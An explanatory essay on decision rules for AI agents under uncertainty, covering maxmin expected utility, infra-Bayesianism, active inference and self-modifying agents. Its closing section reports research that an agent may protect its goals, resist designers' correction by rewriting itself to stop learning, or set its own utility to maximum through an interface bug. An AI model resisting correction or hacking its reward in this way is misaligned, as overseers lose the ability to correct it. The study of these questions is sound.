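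An agent with a prior ranks policies the same way whether it uses average loss or average regret. Regret subtracts the payoff from a different number in each state, but no policy can change those numbers. The choice does matter to a minimax agent, because an empty box guarantees a loss of at least 6. Minimax loss gives priority to reducing the loss in that case, while minimax regret subtracts the part the agent could not have avoided.

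Minimax regret also has a drawback: adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent cannot look inside the box. Opening it has a largest regret of 4 and the safe payment has one of 6, so the agent opens the box. If a bet is added that pays 9 if the box is empty and nothing if it is full, the largest regret from opening rises to 9, while the safe payment's stays at 6 and the new bet's is 10. The agent therefore switches to the safe payment, even though the two original options pay the same as before.

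### Expected utility with a set of probabilities

Both minimax rules ignore everything the agent knows about how likely the states are. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an intermediate rule, *maxmin expected utility*. The agent has a set $\mathcal P$ of probability functions that it cannot choose between, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case average:

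$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_p[u\mid\pi].$$

If the probability of a prize could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, opening the box is worth $10\cdot0.1=1$ at worst and looking is worth $3+6\cdot0.1=3.6$, so the agent takes the safe 4. Looking becomes worthwhile when the lower end of the range reaches 1/6, and opening without looking becomes worthwhile when it reaches 3/4. The upper end has no effect, because every policy here does worst when a prize is least likely.

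On this problem alone, the agent chooses like an expected utility maximiser who thinks the probability of a prize is 0.1. If someone also offers it a bet that pays 10 if the box is empty, it still prefers 4 for certain, since the probability that the box is empty might also be only 0.1. No single probability fits both preferences, because an expected utility maximiser would refuse the first bet only if the probability of a prize were below 0.4, and the second only if it were above 0.6.

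Many people choose like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the best-known case, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second the reverse. The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, so the preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

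A maxmin agent shares these preferences. Its worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 2/3 on "black or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow".

### Infra-Bayesianism

A learning agent also needs a way to update its set of probabilities. If it uses the obvious method, applying Bayes's rule to each one and then planning for the worst again, it may abandon its own plans. Suppose it intends to bet on "black or yellow", and before it commits itself someone reveals that the ball is not yellow. It must then choose between black and red. If the urn has $k$ black balls, the chance of black is now $k/(30+k)$, which could be 0, and the chance of red is $30/(30+k)$, which is at least 1/3. The agent switches to red, even though the plan of sticking with black had guaranteed a 2/3 chance of winning.

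*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning that avoids this reversal by keeping a record of what the agent stood to gain in the cases it has ruled out. It replaces each probability function with a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability function, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is an offset. The value of a payoff function $f$ is the worst case over the set $\Psi$ of such pairs:

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_{\Psi}[f]=\inf_{(\lambda\mu,b)\in\Psi}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

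When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps the original probabilities of 30/90 for red and $k/90$ for black without scaling them up. It also adds an offset of $(60-k)/90$, the chance that it would have won on yellow. Black is then worth $k/90+(60-k)/90=2/3$ whatever $k$ is, while red could be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This consistency makes the agent's choice between red and black depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would have been 0 and the agent would have chosen red. Someone who thinks only possibilities that are still open should matter will find this irrational. A defender can answer that the agent is carrying out the plan that had the best guarantee at the outset.

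In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa present infra-Bayesianism as a solution to *nonrealizability*, where a learner's hypotheses do not include the true environment. A Bayesian learner can then become confident in a badly wrong hypothesis. The problem is especially pressing for an embedded agent, because its world contains the agent itself and perhaps others just as complex. Brittany Gelb writes in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* that the framework grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment.

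An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose someone chooses what to put in the box by tossing a biased coin on even days and on a whim on odd days. The agent can learn the coin's bias from experience while making no prediction about the odd days, when it takes the safe payment. It can also assign ordinary prior probabilities to several partial hypotheses, and it assumes the worst only about what each one leaves open.

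### Tests on slot machines

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They tested it mostly on "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two slot-machine arms. They first gave the agent a single probability function, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner.

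In the next test, an unknown mechanism reset each arm's chance of a reward before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret could reach 0.3 per pull, against 0.5 for an agent that always pulled arm 1. However, each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen arm 2.

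They also tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing 1. The agent found the best policy at every level of accuracy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so this tested how it chose and involved no learning.

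In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified, while the Bayesian agents started with either an accurate probability or a very inaccurate one.

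| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures are for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it, helped little when the prior was wrong, and median regret was still 595.2.

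The reported regrets imply that one pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while in a safe world the same arm yields 0.4 more than the other. Once the agent knows which arm yields more, pulling it has the higher expected reward as long as the probability of a risky world is below 4 per cent. A Bayesian who began with even moderate suspicion of a risky world would therefore have been cautious too. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects an agent from a severely mistaken prior, but in mostly safe worlds it gives up nearly all the reward that the better arm would have added.

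Aryal and colleagues limited their agent to finite outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems where its acts do not change the state of the world. It is still unknown whether the method can work for larger problems.

### Missing probability in AIXI

The ideal agent AIXI already has something like unknown probabilities, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output. If a program predicts a full box with probability 0.1, an empty box with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, then 0.8 of the probability is missing. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that treating it as ignorance is just as natural.

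In their approach the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. In the example, the probability of a prize could then be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, exactly the range used above. To evaluate a policy with non-negative utilities, they use the *Choquet integral*:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. Looking first gives at least 3 for certain and a further 6 with a definite probability of 0.1, for a total of 3.6. The result agrees with the maxmin calculation, and it does so generally, since for hypotheses like these the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility in the set.

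When rewards are never negative and can be 0, this gives the same value as AIXI's standard formula, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, which is equivalent to death. With other rewards, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, act 1 always gives a reward of 1, while act 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. With rewards halving in weight at each step, always choosing act 1 is worth 1, and always choosing act 2 is worth 2/3 if ending means death. If ending means only that the hypothesis stops making predictions, and every reward is known to be at least 1, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. Always choosing act 2 is then worth $4/3$, so the supposedly pessimistic agent chooses it.

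Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity excludes problems such as one that gives a utility of $1-1/t$ for first acting at step $t$, where waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. For suitable utilities, an algorithm can approximate the Choquet value ever more closely from below, but this is not generally possible for the value under the death interpretation. They concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

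### Caution with known probabilities

Risk in the economists' sense can matter even to an agent that knows every probability. An expected utility maximiser can prefer a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff only if extra money is worth less to it the more it has. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation has strange consequences. If the agent would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 however wealthy it is, it must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

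Maurice Allais's original choices raise a further difficulty. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires the utility of $5 million to be above 1.1 and the second requires it to be below 1.1. If each option is treated as a lottery with 100 tickets, the two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, which is nothing in the first and $1 million in the second.

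Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* permits both preferences. List the outcomes from worst to best as $u_1\le\dots\le u_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of doing at least as well as $u_i$. The value of a gamble is

$$u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of its probability. If $r(P)=P$, this gives expected utility. If $r(P)=P^2$ and $5 million has a utility of 2, the gambles in the first pair are worth 0.02 and 0.0121. In the second pair, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so the agent has Allais's preferences. In the box problem it would still look first, because looking is worth 4.5, the safe payment 4 and opening the box 2.5.

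Some defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a guaranteed million, because they also feel regret. If the description of the outcome includes the regret, the preferences no longer conflict with the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* notes that the same reply could excuse any violation of expected utility, in which case the theory would not rule out any preferences.

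In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) explains why Buchak's rule is less extreme than judging each gamble by its worst outcome. Because $r$ is strictly increasing, improving any possible outcome makes a gamble better, whereas an agent that looks only at the worst outcome is indifferent to every other improvement. Easwaran shows that an agent can give the worst outcome infinite weight and still prefer a gamble whose other outcomes are better.

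### The charge of excessive caution

The usual objection to maxmin expected utility is that it is too pessimistic. If the probability that a box contains a million could be anything from 0 to 0.9, a maxmin agent would take a guaranteed 4 rather than open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* calls the rule arguably much too cautious, because it ignores the spread of expected utilities above the minimum.

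Several gentler rules keep the set of probabilities. One takes a weighted average of a policy's highest and lowest expected utilities. With the original range of 0.1 to 0.9, these are 8.4 and 3.6 for looking, so the agent will look if the weight on the highest is more than 1/12. Another rule mixes the worst case with the agent's best estimate of the probability. With an estimate of 1/2, the agent will look if its confidence in that estimate is more than 1/6.

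Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a formula that covers the whole range of attitudes for an agent with a single probability function $p_0$:

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_o p_0(o)\,e^{\beta u(o)}.$$

This value approaches the lowest utility as $\beta$ falls towards $-\infty$, the expected utility as $\beta$ nears 0, and the highest utility as $\beta$ rises towards $\infty$. With even odds of a prize and a $\beta$ of $-0.1$, opening the box is worth about 3.8, slightly less than the safe payment.

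The philosopher Isaac Levi first permits any act that is best under at least one probability in the set. In the box problem, this permits all three policies, because each is best under some probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent therefore needs a further rule, and Levi's final step is to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is best, which here is again the safe payment.

Defenders of the maxmin rule can point out that it guarantees the agent an expected utility of at least the value it calculated, provided the true probability is in the set, and that none of the less pessimistic rules guarantees as much. Infra-Bayesians can add that a hypothesis of unavoidable disaster does not stop their agent from choosing between policies. The hypothesis gives every policy the same value, so averaging it with other hypotheses does not change which policy comes out best.

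The guarantee is only as reliable as the set of probabilities it is based on. A maxmin agent takes the safe payment if its range is 0.1 to 0.9, but looks if its range is 0.2 to 0.9. An agent that doesn't know how the box was filled may have no better reason for choosing one of these ranges than for choosing a single probability.

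## Active inference: minimising risk and ambiguity

Active inference expresses an agent's beliefs and desires both as probabilities, whereas expected utility maximisers and maxmin agents keep the two separate. The agent's goal is a *goal distribution* $c(x)$, which gives high probability to observations the agent wants and low probability to the rest. The agent acts to bring the distribution of its future observations close to $c(x)$.

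The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that an organism must keep its sensations within a hospitable range to survive. The organism's model of the world therefore gives those sensations a high probability. The paper compares this to an optimism bias, because the organism predicts that it will be warm and fed, and acts to make the prediction come true. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) explains how this could work for movement. The brain predicts the sensations that would come from a moving limb, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match.

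The *surprise* of an observation $x$ is $-\log c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is its goal probability. Using natural logarithms, an observation with a goal probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 *nats*, and one with a goal probability of 1/100 has a surprise of about 4.6 nats. The term doesn't imply a feeling of surprise.

### Expected free energy

To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent predicts the states it will lead to, $q(z\mid\pi)$, and the observations it will produce, $q(x\mid\pi)$. It then picks the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is expected surprise minus expected information gain:

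$$G(\pi)=-\sum_x q(x\mid\pi)\log c(x)\;-\;\sum_x q(x\mid\pi)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(z\mid x,\pi)\,\|\,q(z\mid\pi)\bigr].$$

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,r]=\sum p\log(p/r)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $r$ are the same and grows as they differ more. In the formula, it measures how much an observation would change the agent's belief about the hidden state.

The same quantity has another form, which gives the theory its slogan about risk and ambiguity. To derive it, write the information gain as a single sum:

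$$I(\pi)=\sum_{x,z}q(x,z\mid\pi)\log\frac{q(z\mid x,\pi)}{q(z\mid\pi)}.$$

By Bayes's rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $p(x\mid z)/q(x\mid\pi)$. Splitting the logarithm of that ratio gives

$$I(\pi)=H[q(x\mid\pi)]-\sum_z q(z\mid\pi)\,H[p(x\mid z)],$$

where $H[p]=-\sum p\log p$ is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Information gain is therefore the unpredictability of the observation minus whatever would remain if the agent already knew the state. Subtracting this from expected surprise gives

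$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(x\mid\pi)\,\|\,c(x)\bigr]}_{\text{divergence risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_z q(z\mid\pi)\,H[p(x\mid z)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Divergence risk is low when the predicted observations match the goal distribution, and ambiguity is low when each state produces a predictable observation. In the box problem, a look that always reveals the contents has no ambiguity and yields $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) nats of information. A look that is right 80 per cent of the time has an ambiguity of 0.50 nats and yields only 0.19 nats.

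### Goals as utilities

If we set $u(x)=\log c(x)$, expected surprise is expected utility with the sign reversed. An agent that minimised it and ignored information gain would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The translation also works in the other direction, since any utility function on a finite set of observations gives a goal distribution:

$$c(x)=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{u(x')}}.$$

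One extra unit of utility multiplies an observation's goal probability by about 2.7. The two theories therefore differ only in the information term. To see the effect of that term, suppose the agent in the box problem cannot look inside and the safe payment is 5.3.

| Act | Expected utility | Information gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 5 | 0.69 | 5.69 |
| Take 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
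| Open the box, payoffs ×10 | 50 | 0.69 | 50.69 |
| Take 53 | 53 | 0 | 53 |

The sum equals $-G$ plus a constant that is the same for both acts, so the agent chooses the act with the higher sum. With the original payoffs, an expected utility maximiser takes the payment, since it places no value on information it can't use. An active inference agent opens the box, giving up 0.3 on average to learn the contents, even though it has no further decision to make.

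Multiplying the payoffs by any factor above about 2.3 reverses the active inference agent's choice. The expected utility maximiser takes the payment at every scale, because its unit of utility is arbitrary. An active inference agent's utilities need a fixed unit, because one unit has to be worth one nat of information.

The result also depends on whether the goal distribution covers observations or hidden states. Da Costa and colleagues (2024) attach preferences to states. Suppose a state in the box problem consists of the box's contents and the agent's act, and its goal probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the payoff. The box may be full or empty whether or not the agent opens it, so the state has an entropy of $\ln 2$ under either act. Opening the box therefore loses its information advantage, and the agent takes 5.3.

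*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) relates several formulations of expected free energy through inequalities, assuming that the agent's predictions and goals share the same account of how states produce observations. An inequality between two formulas does not guarantee that they rank acts the same way, and these formulations rank them differently.

### Curiosity and caution

Da Costa and colleagues argue that expected free energy improves on expected reward by making an agent both curious and averse to risk. They illustrate this with a maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent has two steps and does not know which arm is which, but a cue in the bottom arm reveals where the money is. They report that an active inference agent fetches the cue and then collects $1,000 for certain, whereas a reward maximiser chooses its first move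 at random.

The reward maximiser in this comparison evaluates its first move without considering the second. If it planned both steps, it would not stay put, because staying averages $0 over the two steps and fetching the cue averages $1,000. It would be indifferent between fetching the cue and trying an upper arm, which yields $2,000 or $0 in total with equal probability.

If the logarithm of its goal distribution rises in proportion to money, the active inference agent should also be indifferent between the cue and the upper arm, because both reveal where the money is and their average payoffs are equal. The agent in the box problem is not averse to risk either when it turns down 5.3 for a gamble worth 5. The goal distribution can make an agent cautious, because an outcome with a goal probability close to zero has a very large surprise and the agent will give up a lot to avoid it. An expected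 utility maximiser that used the log goal probabilities as utilities would be equally cautious.

The case for curiosity is stronger as a description of how people behave. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people explore deliberately and keep their options open. It also notes that exploring usually earns more reward in the long run. Such behaviour is therefore evidence against expected utility only when the information could not have improved a later choice.

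### Planning beyond the next step

Da Costa and colleagues also worked out when active inference maximises reward. They gave each state $s$ a goal probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(s)}$, where $R(s)$ is its reward, and let $\beta$ grow without limit. This has the same effect as multiplying the payoffs in the box problem by an ever larger number, so reward eventually outweighs everything else in the formula. If several courses of action have the same expected reward, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as keeping its options open.

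They proved that even in this limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of acts, then chooses the first act whose sequences score best overall. It does not allow for the agent changing its later acts in response to what happens.

In the original box problem, the safe payment is 4 and looking costs 1. An agent that compares only fixed sequences of actions will open the box without looking, for an average of 5, because "look, then open" averages 4 and "look, then take the safe payment" averages 3. It misses the policy of looking and then acting on what it sees, which averages 6 but is not a fixed sequence.

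A recursive version called *sophisticated inference* corrects this. It starts from the last decision, finds the best act for each situation the agent might then be in, and works backwards, assuming at each stage that the agent will choose well later. In the limit of large $\beta$, this is the same as backward induction, a standard method for maximising expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues proved that in this limit it is optimal over any finite number of steps. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its acts change the world and infers hidden states exactly. Practical versions usually approximate the inference, so they may not be optimal.

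Both theorems concern the limit in which the information term has no weight relative to reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asked what the term contributes when it has weight. His benchmark was the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which maximises expected reward while accounting for what the agent will learn later. He compared it with the policy of an agent that updates its beliefs as it goes but always plans as though it will never observe anything again. Adding information gain to that agent's reward makes it a standard active inference agent.

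Wei proved an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar I\;-\;\left[\frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,\bar I\right].$$

The term in brackets applies only to the active inference agent. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\bar I$ is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy, and $\varepsilon$ and $C$ measure how far the agent's choices and the situations it meets differ from that policy's. Wei concludes that the information term partly makes up for the agent's failure to plan for what it will learn.

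The improvement can be small. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the bracketed term cancels about 1 per cent of the term before it. Lowering the limit on losses does not prove that the actual losses are lower. The proof assumes that every observation supplies at least 2 nats of information, nearly three times what the contents of the box supply. Wei calls his assumptions conservative and notes that the difference between the agents becomes very small where uncertainty disappears quickly.

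His explanation counts against the information term in sophisticated inference, which already plans for what the agent will learn. The term rewards the agent again for information whose usefulness it has already counted. Wei warns that the agent may then gather too much information at the expense of its task, unless the designer makes the rewards large enough to prevent this.

### Information gain with a weight of one

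In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) study a class of problems in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. They prove that, for these problems, minimising expected free energy recursively gives the same policy as maximising expected reward plus $w$ times the information gain, with $w=1$. Designers of agents that maximise this sum usually tune $w$ for each task, and Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference makes this unnecessary.

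In their version, the agent receives the bonus only for acts of observation, not for a final act such as a diagnosis. If opening the box counts as a final act, their agent takes the payment of 5.3.

The agents in the comparison searched the same number of steps ahead and differed only in $w$. In the diagnosis task, the agent runs noisy tests to tell four conditions apart. In the bandit task, it inspects four slot-machine arms before pulling one. In RockSample, it must find and collect good rocks on a grid, and in the inspection task, it must identify faulty components.

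| Task | Average reward, $w=0$ | $w=1$ | Larger $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 ($w=100$) |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 ($w=100$) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 ($w=5$) |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 ($w=5$) |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 ($w=5$) |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 ($w=5$) |

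The bonus made the largest difference when the agent had to choose among many possible observations. When searching for a target hidden in one of 64 cells, the agent with $w=1$ succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time and the agent with $w=0$ 2.5 per cent. In the smaller inspection task, the bonus raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent but lowered the average reward.

These agents looked only a few steps ahead. An agent with $w=0$ that could search to the end of the task would earn at least as much on average as any other, because it would be maximising that average. The results support information gain as a remedy for short-sighted planning, which is also how Wei explains its value, but they do not show that an agent able to plan fully should want information for its own sake.

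The weight of 1 is also arbitrary until someone fixes the unit of reward. Multiplying every reward in these tasks by 10 would have the same effect as lowering $w$ to 0.1. Cooper and Velasquez found that weights between 0.5 and 2 gave almost the same reward in their main tasks, so the exact unit may not matter much there. But when they tested agents planning three steps ahead on 100 random two-state problems, a weight of 1 came close to the best reward in only 32.

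### The derivation from physics

Supporters of active inference claim that its foundation goes deeper than success on benchmarks. Da Costa and colleagues argued in 2020 that it describes any system that persists over time and has a boundary with its surroundings. A system persists if it tends to return to a characteristic range of states after a disturbance, and they identify this range with the system's preferences. The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which inside and outside interact, such as those of the skin.

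In the 2024 paper, Da Costa and colleagues gave a shorter derivation from three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process.
- The agent is *precise*, meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does.
- The possible histories are countable, so that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

They defend precision on the grounds that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. The main step can then be short. Let $z$ be a complete history of the environment, $h$ the agent's experience so far and $a$ its future acts. Since $z$ determines $a$, any history in which the agent performs $a$ satisfies $P(z\mid h)=P(a\mid h)\,P(z\mid a,h)$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

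$$-\log P(a\mid h)=\sum_z P(z\mid a,h)\log\frac{P(z\mid a,h)}{P(z\mid h)}.$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between what will happen given the acts, $P(z\mid a,h)$, and what will happen in general, $P(z\mid h)$. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the first distribution as the agent's predictions and the second as its preferences. Under this interpretation, the most probable acts are those with the lowest expected free energy.

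The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is true of any precise agent, whatever it does. The claim about goals comes entirely from calling $P(z\mid h)$ a preference. On this reading, a commuter who tries to catch the train but misses it on two mornings in five has a preference distribution that gives missing it a probability of 0.4. This description constrains behaviour no more than a utility function fitted to whatever the agent did.

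Precision also leaves the agent with only risk to minimise. If the environment's history determines every observation, the entropy of observations given that history is zero, and so is the ambiguity term. Wei describes a weaker form of the assumption, which requires future acts and observations to have matching entropy and could leave some ambiguity. He leaves open whether real environments satisfy the assumption.

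Kenny questions whether physics leads to this objective. He separates active inference from the *free energy principle*, Friston's general claim that living things minimise free energy, and observes that the principle does not precisely define what an agent should minimise when it acts. Kenny's agents perceive and act by minimising a single divergence between their approximate predictions and their model of the world, without using expected free energy. When they plan, this divergence differs from one form of expected free energy by an entropy term. Cooper and Velasquez cite a related result by Beren Millidge and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that simply extending the free energy used for perception into the future does not produce exploration.

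Da Costa and colleagues distinguish active inference as a principle from the *process theory*, a hypothesis about the computations a brain carries out. Even if the derivation succeeded, it would show only that agents behave as if they minimised expected free energy. Evidence that brains compute this quantity would have to come from neuroscience.

### The dark-room objection

A long-standing objection is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be unexpected. Animals generally look for food and company instead, and many explore.

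Defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's own goal distribution. An animal whose model assigns high probability to being fed will find prolonged hunger very surprising, however predictable the room is. Da Costa and colleagues add that agents seek informative observations, for example by switching on a light in the dark.

A small calculation shows how much this reply depends on the goal distribution. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or switch on a light, which will reveal one of three scenes with equal probability. Each state produces a single definite observation, so ambiguity is zero and expected free energy consists only of divergence risk. If the agent's goal distribution assigns probability 0.1 to darkness and 0.3 to each scene, expected free energy is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, for staying in the dark and $\ln(0.333/0.3)$, or 0.11, for switching on the light, so the agent switches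 on the light. If the goal distribution instead assigns 0.9 to darkness and 1/30 to each scene, the two values swap and the agent stays in the dark, even though the light would give it 1.10 nats of information.

The objection is therefore wrong that every active inference agent would choose the dark room. But the reply depends on giving the agent a goal distribution that favours food, warmth and lit rooms, and minimising surprise does not determine that distribution. To predict whether a particular animal will leave the room, a theorist has to find out what it wants, just as they would when using expected utility.

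## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that pays to look into the box benefits only if it then acts on what it sees. The calculation that valued looking at 6 assumed it would. Suppose the agent expects to follow through only 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it gets distracted, chooses neither the box nor the safe payment, and ends with −1, the cost of the look. Looking is then worth

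$$0.8\cdot 6+0.2\cdot(-1)=4.6,$$

which is less than the 5 it can expect from opening the box at once. If its probability of following through is $f$, looking is worth $7f-1$, so the agent should look only when $f$ is above 6/7.

An agent that predicts its own actions can still maximise expected utility. Most theorists who put a self-model at the centre of agency keep expected utility or expected reward as the goal. They argue that a physical agent can't value its options correctly without predicting its own actions, because other people may alter, copy or predict it, and it may alter itself.

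In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes self-modelling agents for three reasons. An agent with limited computing power has to judge how valuable more computing power would be. It also has to keep other agents from predicting it, and to keep its utility function consistent with its designers' definition as it and the people around it change. Hibbard's agents still have utility functions, which he defends on the grounds that they can express any complete and transitive preferences.

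The box problem shows why the value of extra resources depends on a self-model. A memory aid that made the distractible agent certain to follow through would be worth 1 to the agent, because it would raise the value of the agent's best option from 5 to 6. If the agent already assumed in its self-model that it would follow through, it would see no use for the aid.

Self-prediction is useful to the extent that an agent's present choice does not control its later ones. A critic could object that the agent should simply resolve to follow through. If the resolution would hold, $f$ is 1 and the 80 per cent figure was a mistake. But if the distractions come from a fault the agent can't overcome by deciding to, it loses 0.4 on average by planning as though they won't happen.

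### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Control over later choices is weakest when an agent can change its own program. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will protect their goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates value.

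Each act in their model has two parts, an ordinary act $a$ and a policy $\pi'$ that will choose the next act. (In a variant, the agent picks a new utility function, and its later policy follows from that.) A *realistic* agent values the pair by

$$Q(h,(a,\pi'))=\mathbb E_x\bigl[u(hax)+\gamma\,V^{\pi'}(hax)\bigr],$$

where $hax$ is the history extended by the act and the next observation, $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps, and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value, by the agent's present utility function, of letting $\pi'$ take over. An *ignorant* agent uses its present policy in place of $\pi'$, so it overlooks the effect of the change on its later acts. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.

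| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Accepts only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command would set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent types the command. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it types the command, so it may do so by accident and lose its reason to play well. A realistic agent foresees that loss and doesn't type the command, because playing badly would score lower on its present utility function.

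Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability. If a new policy would choose badly after one of these observations, adopting it would lower expected utility, so an optimal agent does not adopt it. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so the agent may adopt a policy that would behave badly in circumstances that never arise. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The later theorem is more useful for safety because it covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

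Everitt and colleagues point out that the same foresight will lead a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function to resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any habit of exploring that lowers its expected utility. Their theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do.

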